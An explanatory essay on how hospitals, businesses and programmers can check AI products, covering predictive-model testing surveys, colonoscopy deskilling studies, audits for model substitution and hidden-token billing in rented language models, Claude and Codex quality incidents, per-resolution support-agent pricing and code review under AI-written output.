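In 2023 the American Hospital Association began asking hospitals about predictive models, including those for billing and scheduling. Nong and colleagues (2025) analysed the answers of 2,425 hospitals. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 65 per cent used such models. Of these, 61 per cent had tested them for accuracy on their own patients' data and 44 per cent had tested for bias, such as more false alarms for one racial group than another.

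These figures appear to count only hospitals that tested most or all of their models. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, used the same survey and found that 80 per cent had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy. By 2024, the share that had tested most or all of their models had risen to 71 per cent for accuracy and 57 per cent for bias. The table shows how the 2024 results varied. Its last three columns give the percentage of hospitals using predictive AI that checked most or all of their models.

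| Hospitals | Use predictive AI | Test accuracy | Test for bias | Monitor after introduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 71% | 71% | 57% | 58% |
| Part of a hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Leading records vendor | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Other records vendors | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |

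Independent hospitals are much less likely than other hospitals to test AI, but also much less likely to use it. As a result, about one in five hospitals in each group used predictive models without having tested most of them for accuracy, or without knowing whether anyone had.

Nong and colleagues found less testing at hospitals that relied on models from their records vendor than at hospitals that built their own. Yet Chang and colleagues found more testing among customers of Epic, the leading vendor, than among other vendors' customers. One explanation is that many hospitals both buy and build models. In 2024, 56 per cent of Epic's customers that used predictive AI had also built models, compared with 38 per cent of other vendors' customers. Nong's team suggests that building a model and testing one take similar expertise.

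The survey probably makes hospitals' testing look better than it is. The chief information officer usually answers it, only about half of hospitals respond, and nobody checks the quality of the tests. A hospital that spent an afternoon comparing a few dozen scores with patient records could give the same answer as Mass General Brigham.

Most hospitals that cannot test their models probably never had the ability to do so. A rural hospital with 25 beds never employed a team to validate predictive software. Nong says in *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) that such hospitals buy models "off the shelf" that may suit patients very different from their own. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons her team suggested for the lack of testing, including cost,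 too little technical capacity and a belief that nobody requires it.

Hospitals that used to build models and then stopped would be better evidence of erosion. Among for-profit hospitals using predictive AI, the share with models of their own fell from 83 to 43 per cent between 2023 and 2024, but the share testing most of their models for accuracy fell only from 85 to 83 per cent. This is mildly reassuring, but one year is a short time for a skill to fade, and a few large chains could account for much of the change.

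Generative AI, which writes text, is spreading faster among hospitals than testing of the older models did. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, found that 32 per cent of hospitals had it built into their records system in 2024. A third of hospitals with predictive models had done none of the three checks in the table for most of those models. Of the hospitals that did all three, 40 per cent already used generative AI and another 40 per cent planned to within a year. Of those that did only one, 61 per cent already used it, so some of the more careful hospitals may have been waiting to adopt it.

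Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026) report in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* that 61 per cent of hospitals had generative AI built into their records systems in 2025, and 77 per cent used it in some form. The most common use was writing up notes from a recording of the appointment. A doctor can check such a note the same day, which is much easier than checking a sepsis score. Only 29 per cent of the hospitals using generative AI had developed any of it themselves, compared with 55 per cent for predictive AI. If hospitals learn to test AI partly by building it, as Nong's team suggests, fewer buyers may be able to evaluate these newer tools.

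### Polish doctors working without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the colon with a camera and removes growths called polyps. Some of these are adenomas, which can turn into cancer. When a doctor finds adenomas more often, that doctor's patients are less likely to develop or die of colon cancer later, so hospitals track the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma. Detection software analyzes the video and marks possible polyps on the screen.

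Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that had introduced such software. They compared examinations that doctors did without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports that nineteen experienced doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4 per cent) and in 145 of 648 afterwards (22.4 per cent). At the earlier rate they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients.

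The fall is large enough to be hard to dismiss as chance, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for other factors. But the margin of error is wide, from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The review also notes that the patients before and after may have differed, and that detection could have changed over time for other reasons, such as the season.

Workload is another possible explanation. The centres did the 648 examinations in addition to those with AI, so the doctors may have been busier than before, and a hurried doctor can miss polyps without having lost any skill. Comparing these doctors with similar ones who never received the software would have helped to separate the explanations.

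### A Norwegian trial finds no lasting change

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

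| | Before AI | With AI | After removing AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they used it. After its removal, their overall rate was still higher than in the first phase, mostly because the doctors with the highest rates were doing more of the examinations. The top three did 41 per cent of the group's examinations in the first phase and 71 per cent in the last, when some of the others did very few. After adjusting for this and for differences between patients, the researchers found no significant change from the first phase to the last in either group.

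The Norwegian result weakens the case for deskilling but does not refute the Polish study. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error is wide enough to include a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent, almost as large as the Polish one. The trial also excluded polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in how often doctors found them. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with the software than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose skill.

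A small study even suggests the opposite. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that trainees who learned with AI did better on quality measures in later colonoscopies than those who learned without it. The study had only six doctors, which is very few given how much individuals differ. Among the experienced Norwegians, one found polyps in 12 per cent of examinations before the trial's AI phase and another in 37 per cent.

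The evidence for deskilling in colonoscopy is therefore one worrying study that nobody has clearly replicated. None of this research covers doctors who have used AI for ten years, or doctors who never learned to work without it.

### Finding a polyp and judging the software

These studies measured whether doctors can find polyps, not whether doctors or hospitals can tell good detection software from bad. The same distinction matters for programmers who check code written by AI.

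Doctors' ability to find polyps unaided affects how well they can judge the software. When the software marks a harmless fold, the doctor can look more closely, and a laboratory can examine any tissue the doctor removes. But when the software misses a polyp, the only immediate check is a doctor who sees it unaided. If doctors become worse at this, they will notice fewer of the software's misses and may overrate it.

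Personal experience is a poor guide to the software's overall value, even for an excellent doctor. A fall from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent means about six fewer patients with a detected adenoma in every hundred examinations, and a doctor's results can easily vary by more than that through luck. A hospital would need roughly 820 examinations before such a change and as many after it to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it. The trial's statistics suggested that the software wasn't helping the experienced Norwegian doctors, who could hardly have known this from their own work.

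A hospital with good records and a fair comparison can therefore judge the software with help from a statistician who has no experience of endoscopy. It may still have trouble acting on the result. If its doctors now find fewer adenomas without the software than they used to, cancelling the contract would harm patients until the doctors regained their skill, and the vendor could use that to charge more.

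Regular sessions without AI would address both problems. They would give doctors the kind of practice that Bainbridge recommended for plant operators, and they would show what the doctors find on their own. Randomly assigning patients to sessions with or without AI would make the comparison fair. The main drawback is that some patients would miss out on useful help, which is a reason not to hold many of these sessions with less experienced doctors. In Norway, the experienced doctors found about as many polyps without the software as with it, so their patients would have lost little.

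## Rented language models and support agents: checking the product and the bill

A hospital can test its sepsis software by comparing the scores with what later happened to each patient. A business that rents a language model has less evidence to check. It sends text to the provider and gets back an answer, the name of a model and a count of tokens (the word pieces by which most providers bill).

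*Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a reply in which OpenAI's o4-mini solved a school-style problem about a ship. The question took 130 tokens and the output 2,950, of which the customer could read only 326. The other 2,624 were reasoning that the model produced before answering, which OpenAI bills for but does not show. Google also charges for its models' reasoning, and providers typically show customers only a summary of it.

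The customer therefore can't see directly which model answered, how much reasoning it did, or whether the service is as good as it was last month. All three kinds of abuse from the repair trade are possible here. Serving a cheaper model than the customer ordered would be undertreatment. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) describes two ways to inflate the token count. A provider could report tokens the model never produced, which is overcharging, or make the model reason longer than the question requires, which is overtreatment.

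### Testing which model answered

A buyer can test a rented model by asking it what it is. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) found that this can often identify a model's family and developer, but that answers about its size or numerical precision were reliable less than 5 per cent of the time. Precision matters because a provider can save money by quantizing a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer digits.

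Software trained to recognise a model's writing style is more accurate when the models it compares are very different. It can tell models from different families apart about 98 per cent of the time, and larger from smaller models in the same family about 80 per cent of the time. But when Cai and colleagues used it to distinguish original models from quantized copies, it was right about half the time, no better than guessing.

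Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole collections of answers instead. The auditor sends the same prompts to the rented service and to a trusted copy of the model, and measures how similar the answers are. A simple measure counts the positions at which two answers have the same token. The auditor then calculates

difference = similarity within A + similarity within B − 2 × similarity between A and B

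where A and B are the two collections and each similarity is an average. Suppose two answers from the same source match at 10 positions on average, and answers from different sources match at 8. The difference is 10 + 10 − 16 = 4. If both sources were the same model, it would be close to zero. To find out whether 4 could be chance, the auditor shuffles the answers into two random piles many times and counts how often the difference is that large.

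This test has trouble detecting small or occasional changes. When Cai and colleagues replaced a fifth of a large model's answers with answers from a quantized copy, the test did no better than chance. It can also raise false alarms, because honest providers run the same model with different software and settings.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, deals with that problem. The auditor runs each answer through a trusted copy of the model, which gives a probability for every token. A token's surprise is the negative logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens are more surprising. Each answer then gets a score:

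z = (total surprise − expected surprise) ÷ standard deviation

If an honest provider makes its model's word choice a little more random, all the scores shift together, whereas a substitute model produces individual answers whose scores stand out. The auditor first corrects for the shared shift, then counts the answers with a z-score above 3. Too many suggest that the provider substituted another model.

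The method's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9 per cent on each of 26 services that the researchers classed as honest. When a substitute answered one request in ten, an audit of 200 requests detected it at least 69 per cent of the time in 13 of 16 settings. An audit cost less than $0.16 in fees and took two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. In one setting, however, it never detected a substitute that was an older release of the same size, even with 400 requests.

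The number of requests an auditor needs depends on how often the substitute gives itself away. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) uses the formula

m = ln(1/δ) ÷ (ε × q)

where δ is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, ε the share of requests that the substitute answers, and q the chance that one of its answers is recognisable. For a 5 per cent chance of missing a substitute that answers a tenth of requests, the auditor needs about 100 requests if q is 0.3, but about 1,000 if q is 0.03. For quantized models, q depends heavily on the model and on the question.

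Some providers also return the probabilities the model gave its tokens. The auditor can compare these with those from a trusted copy of the model, which Cai and colleagues consider the strongest check that software alone can provide. This comparison can detect quantization, though different hardware causes small discrepancies. In March 2025 OpenAI returned probabilities for up to 20 candidate tokens at each position, and Anthropic returned none.

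Benchmark exams are less sensitive. Cai and colleagues found that Meta's Llama 3 70B scored 78.2 per cent on a general-knowledge exam, while a quantized version scored 77.8 per cent. The quantized version scored higher on a set of difficult science questions. A buyer might reasonably be happy with a model that does equally well, but would want a share of the savings. The buyer's own tasks may also differ from the exam.

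An auditor can easily get a trusted copy of an open model, because anyone can download its weights (the numbers that make up the model). For closed models such as Claude and GPT, the auditor has to compare one service with another. *KBF* (2026) identifies models by the limits of what they know. It recorded a fingerprint for each of 16 commercial services through a fixed route, then tested other services against those fingerprints. This method can expose a reseller that supplies the wrong model, but it can't show that the original maker is supplying the right one, because the maker also supplies the reference. Repeating the test over time would show that the maker had changed something, but not whether the change was for the worse.

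Cai and colleagues conclude that a determined provider can defeat some of these audits.

### Checking the hidden tokens

A customer has even less evidence about hidden reasoning. Wang and colleagues trained small language models to estimate its length from the question and the visible answer. In one test, about 64 per cent of the estimates were within a third of the true length. The estimates are too imprecise for disputing the charge for one reply, but errors in opposite directions cancel out over thousands of replies, so the method is better suited to checking a monthly bill. The small models must also be trained on a verified sample of the provider's own reasoning.

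*Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the audit as a sequence of queries, with the evidence building up after each one. The more extra tokens a provider reports on average, the easier the overcharging is to detect.

Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, point out that a false token count leaves no trace in the answer. Estimating the count can therefore reveal an implausible bill but can't rule out errors in a plausible one. The sums can be large. Wang and colleagues cite one run of a reasoning benchmark that used 111 million tokens and cost $66,772. If hidden reasoning accounted for 60 per cent of that cost, misstating the hidden part by 30 per cent would change the bill by about $12,000.

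A buyer may not need the true token count, because it can give two providers the same hundred tasks and compare the total cost of getting them done properly. A provider will look expensive if it pads its token counts or if its model reasons at length for no benefit. The buyer still needs someone on its staff who can tell whether the tasks were done properly.

### Proof from the provider

Stronger evidence requires the provider's help. The provider can, for example, run the model in a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a chip that can certify which software and model it is running. Cai and colleagues found that this reduced a server's output by less than 3 per cent when it handled 64 requests at once, and by 15 per cent when it handled one. Guo and colleagues cite a higher estimate of about 20 per cent on the same type of chip, and note that many providers use hardware that doesn't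 support the feature. The customer also has to trust the chip's manufacturer.

Guo and colleagues propose cryptographic proofs instead. The provider first publishes a commitment, a kind of digital seal that fixes the model without revealing it. An auditor then sends requests that look like any other customer's and asks for proofs of how the provider computed the answers. Proving every answer would be far too slow, but a small random sample is enough. Suppose the provider cheats on 10 per cent of requests and the check recognises only 1 per cent of the bad answers. Each request then has a 0.1 per cent chance of exposing the provider, and a 95 per cent chance of catching it requires

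ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 requests

This is a trivial number for a service that handles billions of requests a day, and the prototype slowed it by only about 1 per cent.

*Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a method in which an auditor adds a secret pattern of word choices to the reasoning summaries that customers see. Each model has a different pattern, so the auditor can later tell which model wrote a summary. This does not by itself prove that the same model wrote the answer.

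An individual subscriber can't demand any of this, but a large customer could make it a condition of the contract if it had somebody who knew what to ask for.

### What has actually happened

The best-documented problems involve unofficial resellers, which sell access to well-known models at a discount or in countries where the makers do not sell them. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (*Real Money, Fake Models*, 2026) identified 17 such services used in 187 academic papers, and audited three of the popular ones. Of the 24 combinations of model and reseller they tested, 11 failed a fingerprint test of the model's identity and another three differed substantially from the official versions. On a medical exam, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.8 per cent through Google's own service and about 37 per cent through the resellers.

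A buyer would want to know about a gap that large, whatever its cause. The researchers caution that fingerprints are probabilistic and do not show what the resellers intended. They also do not extend the results to the other 14 services. Token inflation by a major provider is so far only a possible abuse, and Wang and colleagues describe the risk without accusing any company.

Official providers sometimes answer with a different model for reasons other than saving money. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Anthropic screened prompts to its Claude Fable 5 model for sensitive subjects such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's own apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered the flagged prompts. Claude Code, the company's programming tool, recorded the switch in a separate log, not in the answer. One tester found that this affected about 8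 per cent of the tasks in its index. Business customers who connected directly got a refusal unless they had chosen to allow the substitute.

A customer can find out which model answered by reading the log. A paying user of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, did so in February 2026 after noticing that it had become slower and felt different. The forum post *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026) includes a log entry that lists GPT-5.2 as the model. This is one user's account, and the check works only if the provider, which supplies the log, reports the switch accurately.

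### The Claude faults of 2025

A model's quality can also fall while its name stays the same. In August 2025 users began complaining that Claude's answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping faults.

| Fault | Main dates | Requests affected | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers set up for a different version | 5 August to 4 September | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, 16% in the worst hour | Weaker answers |
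| Misconfigured servers | 25 August to 2 September | Some to Opus 4, Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, errors in code |
| A flaw in the software that prepares the model for Google's chips | From 25 August, with fixes on 4 and 12 September | Some to Haiku 3.5, and probably to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | The most likely next word sometimes dropped out |

The first fault affected some users much more than others because a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have later requests sent there too. About 30 per cent of Claude Code users had at least one message misrouted. Among customers who rented the same model through Amazon, misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of requests, so sending the same test questions through both channels could have revealed the problem.

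Anthropic's own tests missed the faults. The company said the tests were not sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited engineers' access to the affected conversations. The faults also produced different symptoms on different systems. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with a routine change to how the servers shared their load.

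Such a fault is hard to see in an average. As a rough calculation, suppose a model fails 10 per cent of test questions normally and 30 per cent when misrouted. If 16 per cent of requests are misrouted, the overall failure rate rises to 13.2 per cent, and a tester would need about 1,570 questions before the change and as many after it for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. If 0.8 per cent are misrouted, the tester would need more than half a million both before and after. But a user stuck on the wrong server would see failures triple and might notice within a day.

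Anthropic said that it never reduces quality because of demand or server load. Customers can't verify that, though a bug explains stray Thai characters much better than an attempt to save money does. In its incident notice, *Model output quality* (2025), the company thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults. It admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*, and promised more sensitive tests, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

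### More complaints in 2025 and 2026

Users' impressions are not always such a good guide. OpenAI investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025. Tibo (2025), in *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, reports that the team found no single large problem that explained a steady decline. It found some older hardware that performed slightly worse, which it removed, and a bug that made answers switch language in less than 0.25 per cent of sessions. Some of the decline may have come from how people used the tool, because their setups had become more complex and sessions increasingly relied on automatic summaries of earlier work, which made the model less accurate.

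Claude Code had another period of poor performance in spring 2026. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again identified three causes. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to make the tool faster. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, which made it forgetful and probably also used up customers' allowances faster. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep answers short, which lowered scores on one test by 3 per cent. The company had reversed or fixed all three by 20 April.

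The underlying model service was unaffected, so an audit of which model was answering would have found nothing wrong. Anthropic's tests and its employees' own use did not reproduce the problems at first, partly because some employees were not using the public version. According to Fortune (2026), some customers cancelled, and an AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Anthropic again said users' reports had helped it find the faults, and it reset all subscribers' usage limits.

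Rather than wait for complaints to accumulate, a business could keep a private set of a few hundred past tasks with known good answers, run them every week through the same product its staff use, and record the settings and the cost. This would detect a large drop in performance on the work that matters to the business and help it tell a real decline from a change in its own habits, but it would not catch a fault as small as the one in the first days of August 2025.

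### Support agents billed by the resolution

Many businesses rent a finished support agent to answer their customers, instead of a bare model. Some providers charge for each request the agent resolves, so the buyer doesn't have to count tokens. The bill then depends on how the contract defines "resolved". The table shows the main approaches as of 2025, though prices and definitions change often.

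| Provider | What the business paid for | If the customer stopped replying |
|---|---|---|
| Intercom (Fin) | Each resolution, at $0.99 | Counted as resolved if the customer had not asked for more help |
| Zendesk | Each automated resolution | Could count after 72 hours without activity, if software judged that the answer had dealt with the request |
| Salesforce (Agentforce) | Each conversation, at $2, or each action, at $0.10 | Made no difference |
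| Sierra | Each outcome agreed with the business, such as a resolved request or a customer persuaded not to cancel | Depended on the contract |

Counting silence as success can be reasonable. Most people who get the answer they wanted close the window without saying thank you, and a provider that charged only for confirmed successes would have to charge more for each. But people also go silent when they give up. The buyer can check the number of results more easily than their quality, as with the sprayer that Deere bills by the unsprayed acre.

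The providers' main argument for charging by result is that it shifts risk to them. Suppose a shop has 20,000 customer conversations a month and the software resolves half. At $0.99 per resolved conversation, the shop pays $9,900, the same as it would at a flat price of 49.5 cents for every conversation. If a faulty update then cuts the success rate to 30 per cent and the software passes the other customers to staff, the bill falls to $5,940 when the shop pays by result but stays at $9,900 at the flat price. The provider still has to pay for the computing used in the failed conversations.

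Paying by result has an advantage over paying by the token, because the provider has no reason to pad the model's reasoning and has good reason to notice when the model it relies on gets worse. However, the provider also gains if a frustrated customer leaves quietly instead of asking for a person, so the buyer should check how easily customers can reach one.

### Finding the customers who gave up

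Suppose the provider bills the shop for 10,000 resolutions, and 15 per cent of them were customers who gave up. The shop has paid $9,900 for 8,500 real resolutions, so each one cost

$9,900 ÷ 8,500 = $1.16

That may still be much cheaper than paying staff to answer. But the figure leaves out what the shop loses when customers give up. If half of those 1,500 customers phone later and each call costs $6 to answer, the shop spends another $4,500 and the cost of each real resolution rises to $1.69. Some of the other 750 may never buy from the shop again.

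The shop can estimate the 15 per cent by picking 400 of the billed conversations at random and having its staff check what happened to each customer. If they find 60 failures, the margin of error is about 3.5 percentage points, so the true cost per resolution is probably between $1.12 and $1.21.

The shop can get a more precise estimate from the same number of checks by concentrating on silent customers. Suppose 4,000 customers confirmed that they had the help they needed and 6,000 said nothing. If the people who gave up are all in the silent group, they make up a quarter of it. Checking 300 silent conversations would then give a margin of error of 2.9 points on the overall figure. Sampling from the whole bill would take about 570 conversations to reach the same margin. The shop should still check a few of the confirmed conversations, because a customer can confirm getting help from an answer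 that turns out to be wrong.

The transcript alone is often not enough to judge whether the software resolved a case. If the software told a customer that a refund was on its way, the reviewer has to check the payment system to see whether it was. Reviewers should also check whether the customer phoned, emailed or complained to the bank during the next week or two, and contact some of the customers who did none of these. The shop needs full transcripts that it can match with its own records, and it should ask for them before signing.

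The shop also needs to keep some experienced support staff, who know which refunds it allows, which answers sound right but are out of date, and how customers write when they are losing patience. If less experienced reviewers recognised only half of the failures, they would report a failure rate of 7.5 per cent and a cost of $1.07. Someone also has to draw the sample fairly. A sample chosen by the provider is less useful, even if the provider is honest, because its software may select the conversations whose answers it rated most likely to be correct.

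At five minutes per check and $30 an hour for staff, reviewing 300 conversations costs $750. The shop paid $1,485 for the 1,500 false resolutions, so a review every few months is easy to justify. A business with 500 resolutions a month pays only about $74 for its false ones. It would do better to phone twenty or thirty silent customers, which would at least reveal a very bad service.

The shop could send a small random share of new conversations straight to its staff. Customers also go silent or phone back after dealing with people, so the shop needs to measure how much more often they do so with the software. Random selection makes the comparison fair, because staff otherwise get the hard cases that the software couldn't resolve. If 20 per cent of the software's customers get in touch again within a week and 12 per cent of the staff's do, about 325 conversations in each group would give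 an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Like the doctors' sessions without AI, this also keeps staff in practice.

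## Programmers who delegate code to AI: can they still check it?

Support staff can judge the software's replies to customers because they used to write such replies themselves. Most programmers who review AI-written code have the same advantage because they learned to program by hand. It is less clear whether people who learn with AI will be able to find its mistakes, and whether experienced programmers will keep looking for them.

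### Learning an unfamiliar library

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the first question. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a library (a package of ready-made code) for programs that do several things at once. A randomly chosen half had a chatbot, running on the older OpenAI model GPT-4o, that could see their code and write a complete solution on request. Everyone had written instructions, web search and 35 minutes for two tasks. One task was to write a timer that prints every passing second while other functions run. All the programmers then took a 14-question quiz without AI.

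The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower out of 27. With so few people, the true gap could be anywhere from about 1 to 7 points. The AI group was not significantly faster on average, although everyone in it finished both tasks and four people in the other group ran out of time.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, which come closest to checking someone else's code. Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison, so the result needs to be replicated, but they offer a plausible explanation. The median participant without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the AI group. Some of the errors came from misunderstanding Trio, and people had to learn how it worked to fix them.

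Shen and Tamkin also watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had used the chatbot.

| Use of the chatbot | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then had it write the code | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it repeatedly fix or check their code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
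| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

The people who kept asking the chatbot to fix their code were the slowest and learned the least. The two who had it write the code and then asked questions about that code took less than five minutes longer than those who just pasted the answer, and scored more than twice as high. But the groups were tiny and people chose their own approach, so the difference may not be due to the questions. More curious programmers may ask more questions and also learn more without AI.

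Shen did the research in Anthropic's fellowship programme, and Tamkin works at the company. Anthropic sells coding assistants, so the result hardly served its commercial interest. Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior, but more than half had been programming for at least seven years. None had used Trio, so the experiment measured a failure to acquire a skill, whereas the Polish colonoscopy study looked for the loss of one. The experiment lasted about an hour, and no participant's job depended on knowing Trio. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from coding agents, which need less human involvement than a chatbot.

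A company that tests how well its staff work without AI may find that some of them use it anyway, as happened in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. In the first, 35 per cent of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it, and about a quarter did so in the second, despite stricter instructions. Shen and Tamkin had to use screen recordings to make sure that people complied.

Other experiments have had similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that AI can improve people's work on a task while leaving their later unaided ability unchanged or reduced, depending on how they use it. According to the paper, this does not prove that AI is eroding learning at scale, because company data record how people use AI, not what they learn.

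Many programmers feel that they are learning. In *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before*, Choudhuri (2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, and 37 per cent described doing work that had previously been beyond their reach. They also reported learning new skills with AI. A comparison with learning by hand leaves out the person who could never have built a website before but can now build one and learn something from it.

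### What happened to code review when output doubled

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its developers to double their output within a year, measured by the number of merged pull requests (proposed code changes that colleagues normally review). *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

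| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

By the end, AI had written about 90 per cent of the pull requests. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers did not reach the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. They chose when and how much to use AI, so its exact effect is uncertain, but the researchers' main estimate is that it raised each developer's output by 46 per cent.

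The number of pull requests roughly tripled, while the number of reviewers grew by half. By a rough calculation, the number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. People still commented on about two thirds more pull requests than before, but many approvals came without a comment, which doesn't show whether the reviewer read the code. Similarly, the plant operators Bainbridge described could fill in a log without noticing the numbers.

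The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is good evidence against a sudden drop in quality. However, somebody has to notice a fault before reversing it, so reversals could stay low because fewer people are reading the code. He et al. acknowledge that their measures miss undiscovered defects and code that is hard to maintain. They cite a controlled experiment on maintenance in which developers had no more trouble extending code that others had written with AI than code written without it.

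Human review is also patchy in open-source projects, whose code anyone can read. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests people made with AI closed without an explicit review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI projects at 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written pull requests less often than other pull requests, by a median of 8 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the study weighted its results by contributor, so a few prolific AI users may account for much of it.

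These studies count reviews but do not measure how well reviewers can judge code. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which experienced developers assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests, and trusted an agent's plan to predict what it would do. It also describes approval fatigue, in which people asked to approve one action after another stop paying attention. A programmer can have any of these habits and still be able to find a bug when told that there is one.

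A test with planted faults could show whether programmers have lost the skill of finding faults or the habit of looking for them. They would review some of the code as part of their normal work and some after a warning that it contained a fault. If they got worse only without the warning after a year of using AI agents, they would have lost the habit and not the skill.

### How two similar programmers can end up far apart

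*Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* describes how such a loss of skill could develop. Its mathematical model follows a person's skill, s, and the share of tasks that the person delegates to AI, p. Both run from 0 to 1, as does the AI's own skill, a. The first equation is

change in skill = s(1 − s) × [(1 − p)(1 − s) − D × p × s]

The term (1 − p)(1 − s) represents practice. People learn more if they do more of the tasks themselves and if they still have more to learn. The next term, D × p × s, represents disuse, and D sets how quickly skill fades. The factor in front, s(1 − s), slows the change as skill approaches 0 or 1. The second equation is

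change in delegation = k × p(1 − p) × [(1 − s)² − (1 − a)²]

Here (1 − s)² measures how far the person's own work falls short, and (1 − a)² measures how far the AI's does. People delegate more while the AI does better than they do, and less once they do better than the AI. The constant k sets how quickly they respond.

Suppose Anna and Ben both start with a skill of 0.4, but Anna delegates 20 per cent of her tasks and Ben 30 per cent. The table shows what happens to them over time.

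 The units of time are arbitrary, and the other values are the paper's defaults: a = 0.5, D = 2 and k = 3.

| Time | Anna's skill | Anna delegates | Ben's skill | Ben delegates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 20% | 0.40 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 25% | 0.43 | 41% |
| 4 | 0.55 | 22% | 0.39 | 55% |
| 6 | 0.61 | 15% | 0.29 | 78% |
| 10 | 0.76 | 3% | 0.11 | over 99% |

Both delegate more at first, because the AI is better than they are. Anna practises enough to overtake it and then has a reason to delegate less. Ben also improves at first, but his reliance grows faster than his skill. For someone who starts at 0.4, the dividing line between these two outcomes is about 24 per cent.

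The split depends on people adjusting how much they delegate in response to results. If Anna and Ben never changed the share they delegated, her skill would settle at 0.67 and his at 0.54, a much smaller difference. A better AI is harder to overtake, so in this model it leaves more people in Ben's position.

Ben's employer might not notice anything wrong, because nearly everything Ben submits by the end is the AI's work, which is better than the mixture he submitted at the start. The loss would show only if he had to work alone.

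The model assumes that people eventually become perfect with practice and lose all skill without it. In the main version, people learn nothing from the AI's work. In a version where they learn something from it, Ben keeps some skill, but there are still two separate outcomes. The paper does not fit its equations to data from real people, so it shows that such a split is possible but not how common it is.

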